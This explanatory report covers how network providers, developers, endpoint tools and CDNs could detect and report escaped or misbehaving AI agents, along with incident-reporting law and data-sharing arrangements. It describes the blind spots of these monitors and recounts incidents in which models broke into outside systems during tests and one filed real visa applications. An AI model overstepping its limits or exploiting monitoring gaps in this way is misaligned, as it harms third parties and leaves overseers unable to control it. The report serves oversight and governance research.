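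Legitimate use is the largest obstacle to finding escaped agents in network data. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that model calls are now too common for their volume alone to be a reliable signal. One interviewee, who had spent years trying to flag odd server and browser behaviour automatically, told them "we never really succeeded at that". Because there are few model services, there are fewer places to look, but an escaped agent's calls are also mixed with those of millions of ordinary users.

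The signal is much clearer on a machine that has no reason to call a model, such as a hospital's payroll server. The hospital's network staff would know that the server has no reason to do so, but an internet provider usually wouldn't.

The model service is better placed to monitor agents than any outside network, because it can identify which account made each call and can usually read the contents. The argument from concentration therefore supports monitoring by model services more than monitoring by resolvers or internet providers.

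### Five possible monitors

| Monitor | What it can see | Independence from the developer | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network provider | Lookups, connections or, for a CDN, requests to its customers | Usually a separate company, but some sell services to AI companies | The agent's instructions, its actions on its own machine, and traffic elsewhere |
| Developer | Instructions, outputs and requested actions on its own service | None | Downloaded models, rivals' models and many effects on other people |
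| Compute host | Processor use, outgoing connections and the paying customer | Separate, but the developer may be a major customer | What a customer's program is for, and agents hosted elsewhere |
| Endpoint software | Which program connects, what it starts and what is installed | Usually separate, but the computer's owner controls it | Cloud agents and computers without the software |
| Affected site | What the agent did there | Separate | Who gave the instruction, and what happened at other sites |

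Endpoint software can fill one of the largest gaps in network data by connecting traffic to a program. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents a Windows tool, Agent Detector, that does this. The paper argues that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service unrelated to AI. An ordinary installer, for example, can keep a connection open and run commands just as an agent does.

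The researchers tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, and ran each test five times. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless twin. Agent Detector, which also used the identity of the remote service and the software, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. The test was small, and the researchers scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when the evidence was freshest.

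In a separate experiment, a scan at a random moment detected an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. If hourly scans were independent, eight of them would have a 1 − (2/3)^8, or 96%, chance of detecting an agent that worked this way all day. Hourly scans would usually miss an agent that worked for an hour and stopped.

The study also shows how an internet provider's records and endpoint software could complement each other. Claude Code, a commercial product, left six kinds of evidence on the computer. A short home-made script that behaved like an agent left two: a connection to a model service and a command line it had started. The provider could have recorded the connection but not the command line.

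Developers have the richest data, but their monitoring has gaps too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week test in March 2026 in which one METR employee examined part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. It had not noticed them at first.

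Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give independent evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. The evaluators would work at the company continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and take serious concerns to the board or, if that failed, to a government body. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Evaluators had less access on early visits. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion but could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly.

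These evaluators could use network records to check a developer's account. Suppose a developer's logs show 400 outgoing connections from a test system in one night, but the developer's internet provider has complete flow records showing 430. The evaluators could then ask about the other 30. They could not explain those connections from the provider's records alone, and might not see them at all if the records were sampled.

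Some incidents would leave nothing unusual in network data. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Twenty forms on a busy public site would have looked like ordinary use to a CDN. Anthropic reported them because it knew the model was supposed to be practising.

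### From an anomaly to an accountable report

Suppose a flight-booking agent gets stuck in a loop and reserves 900 seats with one airline. The airline's CDN provider detects the reservations, but it needs more than that to get someone to stop the agent and correct the mistake.

| What the CDN needs | What it would do in this case |
|---|---|
| An identifier tied to a responsible party | Show which company runs the agent, and let that company find the user |
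| A contact | Reach someone who can stop the agent |
| Preserved records | Let investigators compare the reservations with the agent's instructions |
| A duty to act | Require the company to investigate and reply |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each running copy of an agent, because copies of the same product can have different users and behave differently. IP addresses are too unreliable to tell these copies apart. An identifier could also link the parts of a harmful task that one agent had divided among several others, or show that the same agent had harmed several websites.

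The identifier becomes useful for accountability when someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent, which Chan and colleagues call "identity binding". A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only under agreed conditions, much as internet providers can identify a subscriber for a criminal investigation. The airline would learn that a real person was responsible for the agent without learning who it was.

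Internet address registries publish a complaints contact for most blocks of IP addresses, which already offers a partial way to reach whoever is using an address. But the complaint goes to the holder of the block, such as a cloud company or a home internet provider, which would then have to find its customer and pass on the message.

The records have to come from more than one company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that signals of an incident can be split among cloud providers, developers and the businesses that build on their models. Investigators need technical records, such as the agent's actions and any change in its permissions, and organisational ones, such as who approved it. In the flight example, the CDN has records of the 900 reservations, and the agent's operator has the instruction that led to them. If either deletes its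 records before the other asks for them, investigators may never learn whether the user or the agent was at fault.

People also need a way to report problems that no monitor has noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents at generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of them. Such incidents can include ordinary service faults, so the figure may not apply to misbehaving agents. No intermediary company can monitor an agent running on someone's own computer, so Chan and colleagues expect reports from those who deal with the agent to help fill the gap. But if the agent has no identifier, a report may contain little that an investigator can use.

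Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that several civil society groups accepted reports of AI incidents, but that no mechanism committed a government or company to respond.

### Who has to report in late 2026

The reporting laws that Sidhu and colleagues examine apply to those who develop, provide or deploy AI. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as a death or serious harm to property, within 15 days. The deadline is shorter for a death (ten days) and for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (two days). California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

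The Hugging Face intrusion showed the limits of these definitions. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the intrusion fell below the state's threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the intrusion reportable under EU law but warns that future incidents may not be.

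*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explained in September that the United States had no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous activity, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026).

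After the visa applications came to light in October, a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process for AI labs, and that three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents. Yet at the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

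None of these laws and proposals, as these accounts describe them, gives a DNS resolver, network operator or CDN a role in reporting AI incidents. General cybersecurity law can still apply. For example, the EU's 2022 NIS2 Directive requires DNS providers, CDNs and telecoms companies to report significant incidents that affect their own services. An agent that knocked a resolver offline could trigger that duty, but one that used the resolver while attacking someone else normally would not.

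Network providers are also missing from GovAI's account of how the public learned of recent incidents. It credits independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators.

### How network companies already share data

Network companies cooperate voluntarily in other areas. The DNS Operations, Analysis, and Research Center (DNS-OARC) brings together researchers who study DNS servers and companies that run them. Every year, operators around the world record DNS packets over the same 48 hours and contribute them for research.

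Several rules make companies more willing to take part:

- Only those who have signed DNS-OARC's data sharing agreement may submit data or see it, and raw data are confidential unless the agreement's parties specify otherwise.
- Researchers must analyse the data on DNS-OARC's own systems, according to a 2019 presentation, because of restrictions on exporting them.
- Before publishing results, researchers must get written permission and let DNS-OARC check that they have followed the rules.

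DNS-OARC's *Privacy Committee Members* describes the agreement as the main way to control how people use the data, so protection rests largely on contracts and trust. Members also benefit directly, since an early warning from another operator can prevent an expensive failure. In the exchange the presentation describes, operators with more data than they can analyse share it with researchers who have spare capacity. It adds that fees from commercial members pay for a disproportionate share of the storage and analysis.

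A similar yearly collection could show how agent traffic changes, but it would rarely capture an incident. A two-day recording once a year has about a 2% chance of overlapping with a five-day intrusion ((5 + 2) / 365). Companies would also have less reason to contribute, because much of the benefit would go to regulators and the public.

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) are a better model for individual cases. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first in 1988, after a worm spread across the early internet, and many countries now have a national team. A CERT typically receives a report, checks it and contacts whoever can fix the problem. It can do this without a permanent copy of everyone's traffic. A CERT that accepted reports about agents would need contacts at model services and agent platforms as well as network operators.

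Companies also pool signs of fraud. New Business, a trade publication, describes the Global Signal Exchange, through which Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation want companies to share data about online scams. A suspicious web address is easier to share than evidence about an agent, because each company can check the address for itself. A fingerprint that one CDN recognises may be useless to a company that doesn't collect the same features.

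### Objections and replies

**Function creep.** A system built to find dangerous agents could later serve other purposes, such as checking which employees use AI or what a political group is researching. *Detecting Shadow AI* acknowledges that even its limited hourly findings would add up to a record of when each person worked with an agent. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to identities could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

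Contracts can limit how people use the data, and an intermediary can keep identities secret. Agent Detector reads no prompts and shows users a notice when it finds an agent. But a later government or owner could change the rules, and contracts offer little protection against a new law. Preserving particular records after a credible report would be safer than keeping everyone's records in case they become useful.

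**Concentration of power.** Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, keeps a directory of recognised bots, relays model calls and sells bot detection. If it also reported agents to regulators, a mistake or a self-interested decision could shut a new competitor out of much of the web. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring published criteria and having someone outside the company hear appeals. They could also rely on several providers, as Bollinger and colleagues propose, but only a few companies have data on this scale. The monitor would also hold sensitive information from many sources, and the researchers expect attackers to target it.

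Cloudflare and Perplexity still disagreed about millions of daily requests after both had published their accounts. An identifier would help in such disputes, but Chan and colleagues note that a stolen one would make an innocent user look responsible. They also warn that attackers could flood a reporting system with false reports to distract regulators from real incidents.

A provider could guard against this by contacting the agent's operator first, sharing the evidence and its likely error rate, and correcting any report that proves wrong. Requiring people to identify themselves when they file reports would discourage some false ones. These safeguards are practical when a victim's complaint has already narrowed the search to a few hundred sessions. They would fail if a detector with the error rates measured in *ANT* monitored 10 million sessions a day and sent its alarms straight to a regulator,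 because nobody could check 110,000 accusations a day.
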